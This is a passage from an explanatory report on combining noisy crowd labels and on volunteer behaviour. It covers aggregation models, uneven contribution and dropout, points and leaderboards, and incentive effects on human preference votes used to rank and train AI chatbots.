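3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing much.

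Step 3 is the "expectation" step. In the notation of *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), slightly simplified, it is

P(true answer is k) ∝ πₖ × the product of θₘ(j | k) over all annotators m

where πₖ is how common answer k is overall, and θₘ(j | k) is the probability that annotator m gives the answer j that they actually gave, if the truth is k. The symbol ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1.

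Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time says A, and two who are right 60% of the time say B. If A and B are equally common, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1. A therefore has an 80% chance of being right, even though two of the three annotators chose B.

Step 2, the "maximisation" step, counts each volunteer's errors while allowing for uncertainty about the truth. Suppose three answers currently have a 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 chance of being harmful, which gives an expected total of 2.0 harmful answers and 1.0 harmless. Ana labelled the first two as harmful, so she caught 1.7 of the 2.0 harmful answers (85%) and wrongly flagged 0.3 of the 1.0 harmless (30%).

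This is the same calculation that Space Warps used, except for where the error rates come from. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) uses one formula for both approaches, with error rates counted from known answers in one and estimated without them in the other. The Space Warps team also tried expectation-maximisation, with about 74,000 error rates to estimate. It seemed to do slightly better in the second stage, but the test included only 152 simulated lenses, so the improvement may be noise.

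Dawid–Skene's weakness is that it judges people by how well they agree with each other. Its key assumption, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, is that annotators' answers are independent once the truth is fixed. Suppose three people, each right 70% of the time, have read the same misleading guide and give the same answer. The formula gives odds of 12.7 to 1 that the answer is right, but the three are effectively one opinion, with odds of 2.3 to 1. Over many items, it will also overrate their accuracy and underrate that of anyone who correctly disagrees with them.

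In an extreme case, the estimates could be completely reversed, because the model would fit the data equally well if you swapped every answer and assumed that every good annotator was a bad one. Wullschleger and colleagues discuss this problem for a related family of models and avoid it by starting from the majority vote, which works only if the majority is usually right.

### Difficult items and careless voters

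Dawid–Skene treats every item with the same true answer as equally hard. A model called GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties, drops this assumption. The probability that an annotator labels an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the annotator's ability and β, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. On an easy item with β = 2, a person with α = 1 is right 88% of the time and a person with α = 2 is right 98% of the time. On a hard item with β = 0.2, they are right 55% and 60% of the time. A mistake on a hard item therefore does little damage to someone's rating, while a mistake on an easy one does a lot.

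GLAD can represent confusing items but not misleading ones, such as a preference pair in which most people pick the worse answer because it is longer. It multiplies α and β, so a very hard item pushes the accuracy of everyone with positive ability towards 50%, but never below it. The older models that Wullschleger and colleagues study subtract difficulty from ability, so they allow people to be wrong more than half the time. However, they can't detect a misleading item if nearly everyone picks the worse answer.

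MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) accounts for carelessness. *Modeling sequential annotations for sequence labeling with crowds* (2022) explains that it includes a hidden variable for whether an annotator is spamming on a given label. In the model, annotators give the true answer unless they are spamming, in which case they pick without looking, perhaps by always clicking the left-hand option. Someone who pays attention 60% of the time and otherwise picks a side at random will be right 80% of the time.

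These models correspond fairly well to the sources of error that Chew and colleagues distinguish. Dawid–Skene captures each annotator's stable leanings, and GLAD adds item difficulty. MACE comes closest to capturing passing lapses, because it lets the same person be careful on one label and careless on the next.

### When the models beat a majority vote

Wullschleger and colleagues tested all of these methods on their six datasets against the known answers. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a method's labels that were correct with the share of each class's items that it found. "Spread" is the standard deviation of annotators' accuracy, in percentage points.

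| Task | Labels per item | Spread | Majority | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 4 | 24 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 6 | 17 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| Animals that look alike | 5 | 15 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 12 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| Small photographs, many labels | 51 | 6 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
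| Small photographs, few labels | 3 | 6 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 |

The models helped most where annotators differed most in skill. They added 8 to 10 points on music, 1 to 3 on film reviews and animals, and essentially nothing on the photographs, where annotators were about equally good. The gains on sentences were small enough to be due to chance. Six datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, since weighting can't help much when annotators are equally skilled.

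No model was best on every dataset. Dawid–Skene did better than GLAD and MACE on lookalike animals, probably because people confuse particular pairs of species and only Dawid–Skene's confusion matrix records which ones. It did worse than both on music, and slightly worse than majority vote on photographs with three labels each.

One likely reason is that confusion matrices need a lot of data. With ten classes, Dawid–Skene has to estimate 90 numbers for each person, and the average music annotator supplied only 67 labels, compared with about 2,600 for the average animal annotator. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes simpler versions of Dawid–Skene, including one with a single reliability number per person. They can't capture which classes a person confuses, but they are safer when each person has supplied few labels.

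Most volunteers contribute very little. Half of those in Clump Scout looked at three images or fewer. Someone who is right 90% of the time will get three out of three 73% of the time, but someone who is right 60% of the time will still do so 22% of the time, so a perfect record on three items is weak evidence of skill. A common solution is to start each volunteer's estimated skill near the crowd's average and move it away from the average as evidence builds up. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) compared six models that differ partly in how they share information between annotators in this way. According to *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds* (2018), the results showed the advantages of Bayesian models, the family that includes this approach, on language tasks with varying amounts of missing and noisy data.

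Having few labels per item can also make simple weighting ineffective. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators of varying accuracy, some of them hostile. With three votes per item, weighting people by their agreement with the consensus gave the same results as a majority vote, because the estimated weights were too similar for one person to outweigh two. Dawid–Skene beat the majority vote by 6 to 7 points with hostile annotators and by 3.0 to 3.5 points without them. The simulated votes were independent, as Dawid–Skene assumes, so real crowds will probably gain less.

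Shared errors can make Dawid–Skene much worse than a majority vote. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) combined answers from AI agents, which often make the same mistakes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the majority was right 62.4% of the time and Dawid–Skene 50.0%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the scores were 65.0% and 55.1%. The best single agent scored over 80% on both tests, but identifying that agent required known answers. A method that allowed for the overlap between agents beat the majority on MMLU without known answers, but no method did so on TruthfulQA.

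People probably share mistakes less often than AI agents do, but Clump Scout found a clear case among volunteers. Three astronomers marked 1,000 of the same galaxies and ignored many faint blue features that the volunteers had marked. When the team accepted every clump that the software had identified, the list included about 97% of the ordinary clumps that the astronomers had marked, but only about 35% of the list matched an astronomer's mark. For 68% of the clumps that the astronomers had rejected, the software estimated a more than 70% chance of being real, because so many volunteers agreed on them. Better weights wouldn't have fixed this, since skilled and unskilled volunteers alike may have had the wrong idea of what counts as a clump. Images with known answers can reveal an error like this only if they include the kind of feature that people get wrong.

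Preference votes are harder to weight than any of these labels. Dawid–Skene, GLAD and MACE all need several people to label the same items, but most pairs on Chatbot Arena get a single vote, so weighting its voters would require known answers or a model designed for pairwise comparisons. Weighting people by agreement is also risky when the question is partly a matter of taste. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that annotators with valid minority views may get low ability scores. A volunteer who consistently prefers short answers, in a crowd that likes long ones, would look like someone who keeps making mistakes.

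## Who does most of the work, and what happens when volunteers leave?

In most volunteer projects that researchers have measured, a small minority does most of the work. A preference dataset with thousands of contributors may therefore mainly reflect the tastes of a few hundred, and it can change when those people leave.

### Seven Zooniverse projects

*Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (Sauermann and Franzoni, 2015) studied the first 180 days of each of the seven projects that Zooniverse launched in 2010. In that time, 100,386 participants gave 129,540 hours of unpaid work. At $12 an hour, a typical wage for an American undergraduate research assistant, this was worth about $1.55 million.

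On Zooniverse, the most active 10% of participants supplied 79% of the classifications on average, with a range of 71% to 88% across projects. The average Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if everyone contributed equally and close to 1 if one person did everything, was 0.85. Sauermann and Franzoni cite coefficients of 0.75 to 0.79 for open-source software and at least 0.92 for Wikipedia, so Zooniverse isn't unusual.

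On average, only 27% of participants came back for a second day, but they made 85% of the classifications. The average returner therefore made about 15 times as many as the average one-day visitor. The true return rate is probably a bit higher than 27%, because people who joined near the end of the 180 days had little time to come back.

Even committed volunteers came less often over time. Among the 4% of participants who were active on at least seven days, the average gap grew from 5.2 days between the first two visits to 8.3 days between the sixth and seventh. But people who visit rarely can still contribute a lot. *Finding Volunteers' Engagement Profiles in Human Computation for Citizen Science Projects* (Ponciano and Brasileiro, 2015) grouped volunteers in two Zooniverse projects by their pattern of activity. One group stayed with a project for a long time but was active on only a few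 days. It made up 13% of volunteers in one project and 16% in the other, and contributed 40% and 46% of the total time volunteers spent.

Activity was highest at launch, when Zooniverse told its existing members about the project. It then declined, with occasional spikes, often after emails, social media posts or press coverage. One spike came when *Time* magazine featured Planet Hunters in April 2011. Some spikes came from both returning and new volunteers, while others came mostly from new ones. Publicity can therefore change who is labelling as well as how many labels a project gets.

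### How many people a crowd is worth

The effective number of contributors is the number of equally active people who would give the same diversity of input as the real, uneven pool:

effective number = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the number of labels that each person supplied.

Suppose 1,000 volunteers supply 100,000 labels and, as in the average Zooniverse project, the top 10% supply 79% of them. If each group splits its labels evenly, the top 100 volunteers supply 790 each and the other 900 supply about 23 each. The sum of the squares of these individual counts is 100 × 790² + 900 × 23.3², or about 62.9 million. Dividing the square of the total, 10 billion, by this sum gives about 159, so the pool of 1,000 behaves like about 159 equally active people.

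A real pool with the same 79% share would have a lower effective number of contributors, because contributions are also uneven within the top 100. If one of them supplied 10,000 labels and the other 99 split 69,000, the effective number would be about 67.

The formula comes from how personal leanings average out. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers, and individuals' rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If n randomly chosen people contribute equally, their leanings will typically shift the overall rate by 15/√n points, or about 0.5 points for 1,000 people. When contributions are uneven, the effective number replaces n, and the typical error rises to 1.2 points. A developer who treated the 100,000 labels as coming from 100,000 different people would expect an error below 0.2 points.

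### People who vote on AI answers

The best evidence on concentration among people who vote on AI models comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). It analyses 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that hadn't changed. The votes came from about 398,000 identifiers, an average of about three votes each. The most active 1% cast 22% of the votes, so the effective number of voters can't be higher than about 90,000, which is much smaller than the headcount but still very large. A ranking based on a small slice of the votes, such as those in a less common language, could depend on far fewer people.

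Chatbot Arena seems to rely less on long-term volunteers than Zooniverse does. Identifiers seen over at least a month made up 6% of all identifiers and cast 29% of the votes. These figures are approximate because the identifiers come from network addresses, so a person who votes at home and at work may count as two people, and a whole office may count as one. The figures may also be out of date, since Arena reported in 2026 that it had over 10 million monthly users and had collected more than 82 million votes.

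Smaller sites also get few votes from each person. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a free coding assistant that collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users in three months, an average of about seven each. On 3D Arena, where people compare AI-generated 3D objects, the median was eight votes per user. Only 3.7% of users there cast more than 50 votes, and Ebert (2025) concludes from this in *3D Arena* that a few "super voters" don't dominate the site. But given the other figures he reports, those users could have cast anywhere from about an eighth to nearly two thirds of all votes. Contributions to OpenAssistant were uneven too.

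Paid projects can divide the work more evenly. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 paid annotators had conversations with a model and compared its answers. The busiest annotator completed 249 conversations, less than ten times the median of 26.

Publicity also brings bursts of traffic to AI voting sites. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that traffic on a site for comparing AI models that can search the web jumped after major model updates and platform announcements, and fell at weekends.

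### What dropout does to the data

One harm of volunteers leaving early is that a project has too few labels from each person to estimate their skill. These low counts are well documented. Researchers are working on ways to learn individual tastes from sparse data, but *CoPL* (2025) tests this with 8 or 16 labels per user, several times the average per Chatbot Arena identifier.

More labels per person may help less than expected. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines models that predict how each annotator will label a text. The models did better on people who agreed with other annotators, but not significantly better on people who had supplied more labels. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that collecting more labels from someone with unusual tastes won't necessarily make them easy to predict.

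Dropout also removes trained people. In six of the seven Zooniverse projects, the top 10% of contributors worked faster than everyone else, and across all seven they took 14% less time per classification on average. Sauermann and Franzoni found that these people typically weren't faster on their first day, so they probably learned with practice. This is evidence that projects lose speed when such people leave. Preference votes may also become less accurate, but that is an inference, and it is more plausible for tasks with detailed guidelines than for a site where people just pick the answer they like.

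Volunteers don't leave at random, so the pool's tastes may change, which is the most serious harm to preference data. Suppose a site attracts 100 people who like detailed answers and 100 who like short ones, and everyone votes once. Then 40 of the first group and 20 of the second come back, perhaps because the models on the site tend to be wordy, and each casts ten more votes. The final count is 500 votes for detailed answers and 300 for short ones, a 62.5% majority for detail even though the original visitors were evenly divided. More visitors with the same habits would not change that percentage.

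Chen and colleagues show that a pool's standards can change, but not that dropout is the cause. Chatbot Arena visitors can vote that both answers are bad. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of these votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month, partly because votes from the same identifiers became harsher over time and partly because later newcomers cast harsher first votes than earlier ones. Accounting for the kinds of prompts people wrote made little difference.

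Within the same month, votes from identifiers with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers. Harsh judges may stay longer, or experience may make people harsher, and the data can't separate the two. Researchers could isolate the effect of dropout by comparing early votes on the same answers from people who later left and people who stayed.

Choices between two answers were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of clear wins didn't change, even as voters rejected both answers more often. This is reassuring for ordinary preference labels, but the share is an average over many pairs, so it could hide a shift in taste that helped some models and hurt others.

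### Remedies and their costs

Less is lost when volunteers drop out if tasks are small and self-contained, because a person who leaves after one minute has still contributed something useful. Cyclone Center, a Zooniverse project about storms, originally required three questions per satellite image and left the rest optional. In June 2013 it made all the questions compulsory. *Storm crowds* (Barbosu and Gans, 2017) compared activity after the change with that of Galaxy Zoo, which hadn't changed its format. Volunteers submitted fewer analyses in total than expected. Registered volunteers submitted about as many complete analyses as before, while anonymous volunteers submitted more and were also more accurate. Small tasks therefore bring in more contributions, but possibly fewer complete ones. A preference site that asks for a single click will probably get more votes than one that also asks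 for a reason, but each vote will provide less information.

A project can also limit the influence of heavy contributors by capping how many labels it accepts from each person, or by keeping every label but giving less weight to those from prolific people. The table applies both methods to the example of 1,000 volunteers. "Error" is how far off the estimate of how often people prefer the longer answer typically is, in percentage points. It includes random error in individual labels.

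| Method | Labels used | Effective number | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every label equally | 100,000 | 159 | 1.2 |
| Accept at most 100 labels per person | 31,000 | 645 | 0.7 |
| Give every person equal total weight | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.6 |

The cap nearly halves the error even though it discards more than two thirds of the labels, but only because tastes vary a lot in the example. If individuals' rates had a standard deviation below about 3 points, the cap would make the estimate worse. Equal weighting is also less attractive when most people supplied only one or two labels, because their random errors then count for more.

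Limits on heavy contributors make more sense for matters of taste than for questions with a right answer. In Space Warps, people who classified more images had higher skill scores, so a cap could have removed many of the best labels. A simpler first step is to repeat an analysis without the most active people and see whether the result changes. When Chen and colleagues dropped the top 1% of identifiers, the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 1.71 to 1.65 points.

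Capping how much each person contributes requires a way to recognise returning visitors. The French government's site for comparing chatbots, compar:IA, requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain in *compar:IA* that this makes it easier to take part and protects privacy, but the site collects no demographic information, so they can't reweight votes to correct for an unrepresentative pool. Polis, where people vote on statements of opinion, identifies participants by a browser cookie, but *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) warns that this tracks identity poorly over time. Someone who returns on another device can be counted as a new participant and unintentionally exceed a cap.

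Organisers can replace people who leave by recruiting throughout a project, as Sauermann and Franzoni recommend. This takes staff time, and most people don't respond. Lyons and Zhang estimate that an average Zooniverse project attracts fewer than 2% of the site's registered users. Organisers also can't count on a growing supply of volunteers. *Quantifying online citizen science*, which covers more than 14 million accounts over two decades, reports a decline in participation in crowdsourcing projects. Organisers can also use points and badges to keep volunteers, but these have problems too.

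Outreach can also change who volunteers. In Lyons and Zhang's experiment, people who answered the ordinary invitation said they spent 7 to 10 hours a month on Zooniverse, compared with 3 to 6 hours for those told they would replace paid assistants. Fewer than half of the participants answered the survey, so this is only suggestive. A much bigger change may be under way at compar:IA, which had collected about 250,000 votes by February 2026. Its team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital skills programme. If even a modest share of them vote, the rankings could reflect students' tastes much more than before.

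A project can detect such changes by showing some of the same answers to each new group of volunteers. If the groups judge them differently, the volunteers have changed. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this on 18 unchanged models. For each model, they measured the monthly change in "both are bad" votes on pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that from the change on pairs that did. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

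Chen and colleagues' method sends some votes to old models instead of new ones, and visitors who came for the latest chatbots may get worse answers. It also holds only the models fixed, while the questions still vary. Chen and colleagues suggest reusing exact pairs of questions and answers as a stricter test, but visitors would then spend some of their time judging answers to questions they hadn't asked.

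## Do points, badges and leaderboards improve the data?

Many volunteer projects motivate people with points, levels, badges, leaderboards or game play (gamification). These features can get volunteers to do more work, but there is much less evidence that they make the work more accurate. They are also particularly risky for preference labels, because if people earn points for agreeing with each other, some will report what they expect others to like.

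### Ranks in Old Weather

Volunteers for Old Weather, another Zooniverse project, transcribe weather records from ships' logbooks. They start as cadets and can rise to lieutenant and then captain by transcribing pages, according to Scientific American's *Volunteers Plug Holes in the Climate Record*. Each ship has only one captain, the volunteer who has transcribed the most pages (Zooniverse, 2013).

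By then, volunteers had read more than a million pages in three years. The project's lead scientist, Philip Brohan, estimated that their first six months of work would have taken a professional 28 years. Neither figure shows how much the ranks contributed, because the project had no comparison group without ranks.

In *I want to be a captain! I want to be a captain!*, Eveleigh, Jennett and colleagues (2013) studied the ranks and found that competition could make the task stressful and discouraged people when one player had a lead nobody could overcome. If a captain has done 2,000 pages and does 20 more each day, a newcomer who does 30 a day will need 200 days to catch up. Fixed thresholds, such as 100 pages for lieutenant, and leaderboards that restart every week avoid this problem. But both still count pages, so neither rewards a volunteer for stopping to check a smudged temperature.

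Game features may do more to keep volunteers than to recruit them. For *Do games attract or sustain engagement in citizen science?*, Iacovides et al. (2013) interviewed four players of Foldit, a game about folding proteins, and four players of Eyewire, a game about mapping brain cells. Game elements weren't necessary to attract these players but seemed to help sustain their interest. Eight interviews are very little evidence, and they can't show how many other people left after seeing a leaderboard.

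### A progress counter in Louisiana

Even a simple counter may greatly increase the number of images volunteers label. In a project run with Healthy Gulf, an environmental group, volunteers looked for signs of wetland loss or restoration in aerial images of the Louisiana coast. Some of them saw a counter showing how many of 387 images they had labelled. In *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science* (2022), Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues report that these volunteers labelled an average of 135 images each, compared with 65 for volunteers who didn't see the counter.

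In both groups, many people left after fewer than ten images. The difference came largely from the many volunteers who saw the counter and finished the whole set. If everyone else had kept averaging 65 images, about 22% of volunteers would have had to finish all 387 to raise the average to 135, and they would have supplied about 62% of the labels. A counter can therefore increase the share of labels that come from the most active volunteers as well as the total number of labels. That concentration matters more for preference labels than for labels on images of wetlands.

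Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the counter's total of 387 images may have given people a target or reassured them that the task had an end. Some may also have felt compelled to finish. When the team tried the counter on paid crowdworkers, some seemed to think they had to label all 387 images, so the team turned it off for them.

The doubling is only suggestive, because this was a retrospective analysis, not an experiment. The project removed the counter partway through data collection, so the two groups may have differed in when they joined or how they heard about the project. The team also changed the site's appearance and tested other small features during this period. Gandhi and colleagues therefore ran no significance tests. They found no correlation between how many images a person labelled and how accurate they were, which is mildly reassuring. But they didn't compare accuracy between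 people who saw the counter and those who didn't.

A preference site could copy the idea by offering comparisons in batches of 30, which would give people a goal without rewarding any particular answer.

### Explaining the task instead

The randomised Zooniverse experiment with photographs of Kenyan rangeland is better evidence, though it tested the effect of what volunteers were told, not of game features. Volunteers were more accurate when the invitation and project page explained what their work would contribute to, and perhaps also when they were told that they would replace paid assistants. Each message added only one sentence to the invitation.

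The messages didn't reduce the number of people who took part. Each version of the invitation went to 1,100 people. Of these, 61 responded to the ordinary invitation, 72 to the one about the project's purpose and 64 to the one about replacing assistants. People who got either message classified fewer images each, but Lyons and Zhang found no change in the total time they spent. Those told about replacing assistants spent significantly longer on each image.

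Lyons and Zhang think the messages probably attracted people who suited the task better. In the survey, people told about replacing assistants were less likely to say they had science-related work experience, so the pool seems to have changed. The message may also have made people more careful.

Higher accuracy didn't mean more correct classifications. For example, a group that got 45% of 100 images fully right would produce 45 correct classifications, while a group that got 35% of 200 images fully right would produce 70. The ordinary invitation produced more correct classifications on average than the one about replacing assistants, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Lyons and Zhang calculate that it would have been significant with 260 contributors per version and the same averages.

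Which invitation is better depends on how many labels a project collects for each item. If it collects many, it can tolerate some careless ones. On a site where each pair of chatbot answers gets one vote, fewer but more careful votes may be more useful.

### Accuracy in a game about language

Phrase Detectives is a game in which players work out what words refer to. In "The parrot is dead. He has ceased to be," for example, they would link "He" to "The parrot". Chamberlain, Poesio and Kruschwitz describe its incentives in *A new life for a dead parrot* (2009). Players got a point for every decision and extra points for agreeing with others. The game also had named levels and weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. The top three scorers each month won £75, £50 and £25, and a weekly £15 prize went to the player who made a randomly chosen annotation.

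Chamberlain and colleagues intended the game's rewards to encourage quality more than quantity. Early versions showed players how long each annotation took. Speed didn't affect the score, but players complained of time pressure, so the team hid the timer. The top ten of the game's 750 players made 73% of the annotations. Most of the heavy contributors had a background in language, so the game may have succeeded mainly by finding a few skilled enthusiasts.

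*Constructing An Anaphorically Annotated Corpus With Non-Experts* (Chamberlain, Kruschwitz and Poesio, 2009) compared the answers of an annotation game's players with those of two experts on 154 phrases from five completed Wikipedia texts. The players' most popular answer matched each expert's about 84% of the time, while the experts matched each other 94% of the time. When an expert's answer differed from the players', the expert accepted the players' answer as another possible reading in 60% of cases.

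The 84% figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 70% of the phrases mentioned something for the first time, and someone who always answered "new" would have been right on all of those. On phrases that referred back to something, players chose the same earlier mention as the experts only 70% to 73% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 93% of the time.

A later analysis of a much larger set showed the weakness of relying on the majority answer. In *A Crowdsourced Corpus of Multiple Judgments and Disagreement on Anaphoric Interpretation*, Poesio, Chamberlain and colleagues (2019) compared players' answers with expert labels on 45 texts. The majority answer was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 92.2% for a model that estimated each player's skill at each kind of phrase. The gap was largest for phrases that describe something already mentioned, such as "a teacher"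 in "John is a teacher", where the majority identified 10% and the model 72%.

The points system could have made this worse. When the first group of players disagreed, the game asked others to accept or reject each answer, and gave them a point for each of the first players they agreed with. If six of eight players made the common mistake and two were right, someone who accepted the mistake would earn six points, while someone who rejected it would earn two. Players who knew what others usually said could therefore score more by repeating it. There is no evidence of how many did so, and the game also trained players on texts with known answers.

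These figures can't show whether the points helped or hurt, because there was no version without points for comparison. *Exploring Data Quality in Games With a Purpose* (Prestopnik, Crowston and Wang, 2014) compared two citizen science games, one of them a fantasy game in which classifying things was only a way to advance. The researchers saw players cheat in the fantasy game, but their classifications weren't significantly less accurate than those in the other game. So cheating doesn't always do measurable damage, but the study doesn't show how either game would compare with no game at all.

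### How OpenAssistant awarded points

OpenAssistant used a more elaborate system to collect its chatbot conversations. Kilcher and colleagues describe how it worked:

1. Volunteers earned points for completing tasks, with more for harder ones. Writing a reply as the assistant earned more than writing an opening question.
2. Many points came later and depended on other people. A reply earned more if others judged that it wasn't spam and ranked it highly.
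3. A reply could also lose points if other users labelled it as spam or voted it down.
4. Points counted towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards, and people rose through levels as their totals grew.
5. Moderators had a separate list, the "Trollboard", which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. They could delete a single message or everything a user had written.

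The delayed points went to people who wrote replies, which pushed them to please the rankers. If rankers liked long, confident replies, writing more of them would be a good way to climb the leaderboard. The guidelines told rankers to ignore length and writers to be concise, but the page for writing replies had a progress bar to encourage longer messages. Kilcher and colleagues don't describe any bonus for ranking replies the way others did, so the scheme didn't obviously push rankers to conform.

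The rewards also gave volunteers a reason to cheat. They could earn points quickly by pasting in answers from ChatGPT, which rankers might like. The project prohibited this, banned people it caught and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model", but Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these checks couldn't catch everything. Public leaderboards also created a possible conflict of interest, because volunteers could be asked to rank a rival's reply. The project collected three rankings for each set of replies, so one hostile ranker would usually have had little influence.

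Kilcher and colleagues call the Trollboard effective but give no figures. A list of suspected trolls needs to account for how much each person has written. A volunteer who has written 2,000 messages, 1% of which got one down-vote each, has 20 down-votes, while a troll with 15 messages, all voted down once, has only 15. Ranking people by total down-votes would put the good volunteer above the troll.

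In the project's survey, 62% of respondents found the tasks enjoyable and engaging, and 41% found them repetitive. The survey went out on the project's chat server, where active contributors were more likely to see it, so it probably missed many people who had lost interest.

There was no comparison group, so the effect of the points on quality is unknown. A future project could randomly hide points and leaderboards from half its volunteers, then have experts judge both groups' work without knowing which group it came from. It should also check how many people stayed in each group and whether their preferences differed, because a leaderboard could change who contributes without changing how carefully any individual works.

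### The problem with rewarding agreement

Suppose Ana prefers answer B but expects 70% of other people to choose A. If she gets a point for matching one randomly chosen person, she can expect 0.7 points for reporting A and 0.3 for reporting B. Rewarding her for matching a majority makes honesty even more costly:

| Ana gets a point for matching | Chance of a point if she reports A | Chance of a point if she reports B |
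|---|---|---|
| One other person | 70% | 30% |
| The majority of 5 people | 84% | 16% |
| The majority of 25 people | 98% | 2% |

Some volunteers will report B anyway because they care about the project more than the points. But even partial conformity can distort a reward model. If 60% of people prefer A, and half of those who prefer B report A instead, the data will show 80% support for A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who choose A. The gap should be 0.41, but the distorted votes would make it 1.39, more than three times as large.

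If volunteers learn that longer answers usually win, they can all pick the longer answer without reading either one, and agreement statistics won't detect it. Kappa would be close to 1, because everyone would pick the same side in each comparison and the longer answer is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Developers who screen annotators by how well they agree with staff, as OpenAI did, create a similar incentive even without points.

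The problem is usually milder for galaxies, because volunteers are all looking at the same object. Suppose spiral and smooth galaxies are equally common and each volunteer identifies them correctly 80% of the time. If Ben sees a spiral, there is a 68% chance that another volunteer will say "spiral" too, so he does best by reporting what he saw. Ana may also learn a little about other people's tastes from her own preference for B, but if she already knows that most people disagree with her, she has no such reason to report her preference honestly.

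Rewarding agreement can still discourage volunteers from reporting rare objects. If only 5% of images contain a gravitational lens and volunteers are right 80% of the time on both kinds of image, someone who thinks they see a lens should expect only 30% of others to report one, so they would earn more by saying there was none. Astronomers can catch this by adding images with known lenses, as Space Warps did. This check doesn't work for preferences, because there is no known answer to which of two poems a volunteer prefers.

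### Rewards that don't depend on agreeing

The simplest alternative is to give everyone the same number of points for each completed comparison. Ana then has no reason to hide her preference, but she has a reason to rush. If reading both answers takes a minute and clicking at random takes ten seconds, she earns points six times as fast by clicking at random. A daily limit on points would reduce this incentive, though it wouldn't make anyone read more carefully.

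Test items, such as pairs in which one answer contains a definite error, can also catch people who don't read the answers. A project could include ten of them and award a bonus to anyone who gets at least eight right. Someone who is right on 90% of such pairs would get the bonus 93% of the time, while someone who guesses would get it about 5% of the time. The tests must look like ordinary pairs, or people will be careful only on the tests. They must also contain real errors, because if the "correct" answer is just the one the developer likes, volunteers will learn to copy the developer's taste.

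A cleverer approach is to ask people to predict how others will vote. In *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) describe the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In simplified form, the score for an answer is

score = ln(actual share of votes / predicted share of votes)

Ana expects 30% of people to choose B. Because she likes B herself, she may think it is more popular than most people realise, and that their average prediction will be only 20%. She would then expect a score of ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41 for reporting B and ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13 for reporting A. Her honest answer, B, now has the higher expected score, even though she expects to be in the minority.

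This depends on what Ana believes about other people's predictions. If she thinks they will overestimate support for B, putting it at 35%, she should expect a score of −0.15 for reporting B and 0.07 for reporting A, so she would do better by lying. The method also assumes that other people answer honestly, and it may be hard to explain to volunteers.

Predictions of how others will answer can also help find the right answers. Hosseini and colleagues asked 1,152 paid crowdworkers to rank countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price, and in most cases to predict how others would rank them. In one test, people ranked four items at a time and the researchers combined their answers into a ranking of 50. When one standard method used votes alone, its ranking had a correlation of 0.13 with the true order. Adding the predictions raised this to 0.54.

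Participants in that experiment got $0.50 for completing the quiz and another $0.50 for remembering one of their earlier answers, whatever they voted or predicted, so it didn't test whether rewards make people honest. Its way of combining answers also suits facts better than tastes. It favours answers that are more popular than people predicted, because these may reflect knowledge that most people lack. If 40% of people prefer B and everyone predicted 30%, it favours B even though 60% prefer A. A preference site could use predictions to calculate rewards, but it shouldn't use them to overrule the votes.

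## What changes when there is no right answer?

If two volunteers name different animals in the same photograph, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement about which answer is better doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is wrong. For example, one question in MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between AI answers, asks whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Annotators disagreed about which was better, and neither choice seems like a mistake.

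When a question has no right answer, people can disagree about which response is better for four reasons. Some vote without reading carefully. Some understand the task differently, perhaps because the instructions don't say whether "better" means more informative or quicker to read. The responses may be so close in quality that almost anything can decide the vote. Some people also want more detail than others.

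| Source of disagreement | Would the same person repeat the label? | Effect of collecting more labels | Is it error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often not | Mostly averages out | Yes |
| Unclear instructions | Usually | Remains | Yes, but it's the project's error |
| Near-equal answers | Often not | Approaches an even split | No |
| Taste or values | Usually | Approaches the group's real split | No |

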